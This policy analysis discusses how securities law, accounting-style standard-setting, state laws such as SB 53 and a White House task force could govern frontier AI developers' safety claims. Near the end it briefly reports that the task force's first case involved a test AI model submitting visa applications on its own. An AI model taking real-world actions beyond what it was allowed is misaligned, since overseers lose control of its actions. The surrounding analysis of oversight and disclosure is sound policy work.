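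The SEC has punished companies for exaggerating their use of AI, a practice known as AI-washing. In 2024, two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid $400,000 between them for false claims about using AI. In January 2025, the agency found that Presto Automation had misled investors by claiming that its drive-through ordering system removed the need for human order-takers, when most orders still required human help.

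Investors also sue over such claims. Strauss and colleagues report 7 class actions over misleading AI statements in 2023, 14 in 2024 and 12 in the first part of 2025. They call this growth nearly exponential, which is too strong a conclusion from three small numbers.

The SEC's cases concerned how much AI a company used or how well it worked. Investors had an obvious reason to care, since a product that needs hidden human labour costs more to run. The SEC would find it harder to use the same law against a false statement that a model poses little risk of catastrophe, because it would have to show that the statement mattered to investors.

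Securities law has a useful way of dealing with opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion in the documents a company files to sell shares to the public can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about the opinion's basis. One of the Court's examples was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. If Harrow, the hypothetical developer, told investors that it considered its model low-risk but left out its own worrying tests, it couldn't defend itself merely by proving that it believed what it said.

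#### Private companies and what filings contain

Many leading developers grew large without having to file public reports. A private company must register with the SEC once it has enough shareholders. In 2012, Congress raised the threshold from 500 holders to 2,000, or 500 who lack the wealth, income or expertise to count as accredited investors. Employees who receive shares as pay don't count, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one holder. Strauss and colleagues want Congress to reverse these changes because they let companies like OpenAI raise billions while staying private.

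Private companies are still subject to laws against fraud. In 2025, federal authorities charged the founder of Nate, a private shopping app, with misleading investors who had put in more than $42 million. He allegedly told them that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers overseas did so by hand. But fraud law punishes a private company for misleading investors and doesn't require it to disclose anything to the public.

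Being publicly traded doesn't guarantee useful disclosure either. Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related event reports that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. Almost all concerned commercial matters such as partnerships, computing deals and financial results. Annual reports contain more about risk, and 56 per cent of the 500 largest American companies listed AI as a risk in 2024, but much of the language is generic. Google and Meta are already subject to these reporting rules, which have not made them publish the evidence behind their system cards.

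The investor disclosure system is good at producing information that helps people value a company. Anthropic's warning to prospective investors about possible legal claims, for example, helps them decide what an Anthropic share is worth, but it doesn't help anyone judge whether a particular model is safe. That would require information about tests, thresholds and failures.

#### Why protecting investors is different from protecting the public

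Shareholders can lose only what they have invested, but the public's losses have no such limit. Suppose Harrow is worth $50 billion and has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm to the public is $1 billion a year. Harrow's shareholders can lose at most $50 billion, so their expected loss is $50 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the company's value. A reasonable investor might ignore a risk of that size, even though the public's expected loss is 20 times larger.

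Investors may even prefer a dangerous decision. If releasing a model two months early would raise Harrow's value by 10 per cent, shareholders could profit from accepting a small chance of a disaster that would mostly harm other people. They could read an accurate report of the risk and still have no reason to object.

Congress could tell the SEC to require safety disclosures whether or not they matter to investors, as it did for payments by mining companies. Without that instruction, the agency's legal case for requiring them would be weak. The SEC adopted a rule on climate disclosures in March 2024, suspended it within weeks when opponents sued, and stopped defending it in court a year later. Securities law is therefore likely to be most useful as an additional check on claims that a developer makes for other reasons.

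### How accounting separates power from expertise

Accounting is a better model for writing the standard than for deciding what matters. Congress gave the SEC power over public companies' accounts in the 1930s, but the agency has mostly left the detailed standards to private experts, who since 1973 have been the members of the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB). They work full-time, must cut their ties with former employers, and publish drafts for comment. Public companies must follow the board's standards because the SEC recognises them.

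The board originally relied on voluntary contributions, including from the accounting firms and companies that its standards affected. After accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress replaced this system with a compulsory levy in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Public companies pay in proportion to their market value, with an exemption for the smallest, and the SEC reviews the board's budget each year. A company that dislikes a new standard therefore can't punish the board by withholding money.

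The same Act limits the influence of accounting firms by requiring that most of the trustees who oversee a recognised standard-setter have had no connection with an audit firm for at least two years. It also created a separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, to inspect the firms that audit public companies.

| | Company accounts | AI safety claims in the United States |
|---|---|---|
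| Who has legal power over the standard | The SEC | No federal agency |
| Who writes the details | The FASB | Each developer, with an industry body planned |
| Who pays the writers | Public companies, through a compulsory levy | Developers, voluntarily |
| Who inspects the auditors | A separate oversight board | No federal body |

The levy would be the easiest part to copy. Suppose an AI standards board cost $60 million a year and the largest developer paid a third. If funding were voluntary, that developer could threaten to withdraw its $20 million whenever it disliked a proposed test. A compulsory levy would collect the same amount and prevent the developer from withdrawing it.

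The levy protects the FASB from companies that stop paying, but companies can still put pressure on it through politicians. In 1993, the board proposed counting share options for employees as an expense, which would have reduced many technology companies' reported profits. The companies campaigned against the proposal, and the Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution opposing it. The board settled for requiring companies to disclose the cost in a note. It required them to deduct the expense in 2004, two years after Congress created the levy. But in 2009, during the financial crisis, it loosened its rules on valuing assets within weeks after members of Congress demanded a change.

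An AI standards board would also hear from a narrower range of companies than an accounting board does. Banks, manufacturers and retailers often want different things from an accounting standard, while the few frontier AI developers share many interests. To create a comparable balance, lawmakers would need to give votes to investors, business customers, security researchers and public-interest groups.

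More fundamentally, errors in AI risk estimates are harder to detect than errors in financial accounts. A company that overstates its profits will usually run short of cash eventually, which tends to expose the error, but a developer that understates a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe could be wrong for decades without anyone finding out. An AI board could therefore more safely begin with rules on recording tests and reporting results, where auditors can find errors, than with a common definition of acceptable risk.

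The industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning could supply the experts for a standards board. The board would still need a public authority above it to make its standards compulsory and to reject weak ones. Congress would have to create that authority, and would have to use the word "shall" in the law to give it a duty to act. Even in accounting, the law says that the SEC "may" recognise a private board's standards, but doesn't require it to.

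### How far Washington can stop the states

Until Congress acts, state laws contain the only binding American duties written specifically for frontier safety claims. If a federal law preempted SB 53 and its counterparts without replacing their requirements, developers would again decide for themselves what to publish.

The President can't overturn state laws by executive order, so the administration has tried to challenge them in court and put financial pressure on the states. The Justice Department set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026, as the executive order required. The department joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI Act in April, and a court halted enforcement after the state agreed to a pause. Jung counts this as the task force's first victory. But Colorado replaced the law in May before any judge had ruled on its validity, so the case provides little evidence of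 whether a similar challenge to SB 53 would succeed.

Bullock considers a challenge to laws like California's SB 53 unlikely to succeed on the grounds that they unconstitutionally burden trade between states. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that states generally may regulate products sold within their borders unless they discriminate against businesses from elsewhere. SB 53 applies equally to developers in California and Texas. The First Amendment is probably a greater threat to disclosure laws, and companies can bring a First Amendment challenge without the government's help.

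The order puts financial pressure on states by telling Commerce to deny certain federal broadband grant funds to those with laws on its list of onerous ones. Bullock estimates that more than $21 billion could be at stake nationally, and thinks this threat has more potential to affect state legislation than anything else in the order. It would work best on states with small budgets and large rural populations. California and New York could more easily afford to lose the money. Commerce had not issued the funding conditions by June, and Bullock thinks states would have a decent chance of defeating them in court.

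If Commerce publishes a list, SB 53 may not be on it. A leaked draft of the order criticised the law by name and mocked fears of catastrophic risk, but the final version did neither. Bullock concluded that the law's inclusion had gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

Only Congress can preempt state AI laws broadly, and it has been reluctant to do so. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In January 2027, the question passes to a House with a Democratic majority, where Representative Trahan wants her revised FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws that protect people less than it does.

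A federal floor could produce years of litigation over whether state rules are more protective. Suppose federal law required developers to publish a short summary of their tests, and a state required them to send the full results to an official in confidence. The state's rule would provide more evidence to fewer people. A court would struggle to say which rule was more protective unless Congress had named the state laws it meant to keep or given an agency the power to decide.

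### The White House task force

The administration has asked a task force, which it calls the Super Intelligence Force, to decide how the government should handle advanced AI. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which started a 120-day period for the decision, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The period ends on 12 February 2027. The task force has commissioned a report from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", the last of which could include a disclosure standard.

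Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the group. He ran the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows disclosure law well. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, a senior defence official; and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that has funded opposition to state AI laws. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) reported Ferguson's role in early October. That role puts the head of the agency that polices deceptive claims inside a White House group that negotiates with the companies making them. Trump had also dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members in 2025, leaving no Democrats on the commission to object.

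Michael is building a system through which developers would warn the government early about break-ins, hacks and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders have told companies they will not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". The task force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. But the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, and its leaders' warning doesn't create a legal duty to report. A developer that stayed silent might lose government contracts or the President's favour, which could matter more than a fine, but companies would have no published rule on what to report and when.

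The task force could recommend that Congress create a regulator, give legal force to the auditing promises that six companies made in September, or continue with voluntary measures. The first two would need legislation, or at least an agency with suitable powers. Ferguson's FTC could act without waiting for either by using section 6(b) to order every frontier developer to hand over the test records behind its latest safety claims, although nobody outside the agency could compel it to send the orders.
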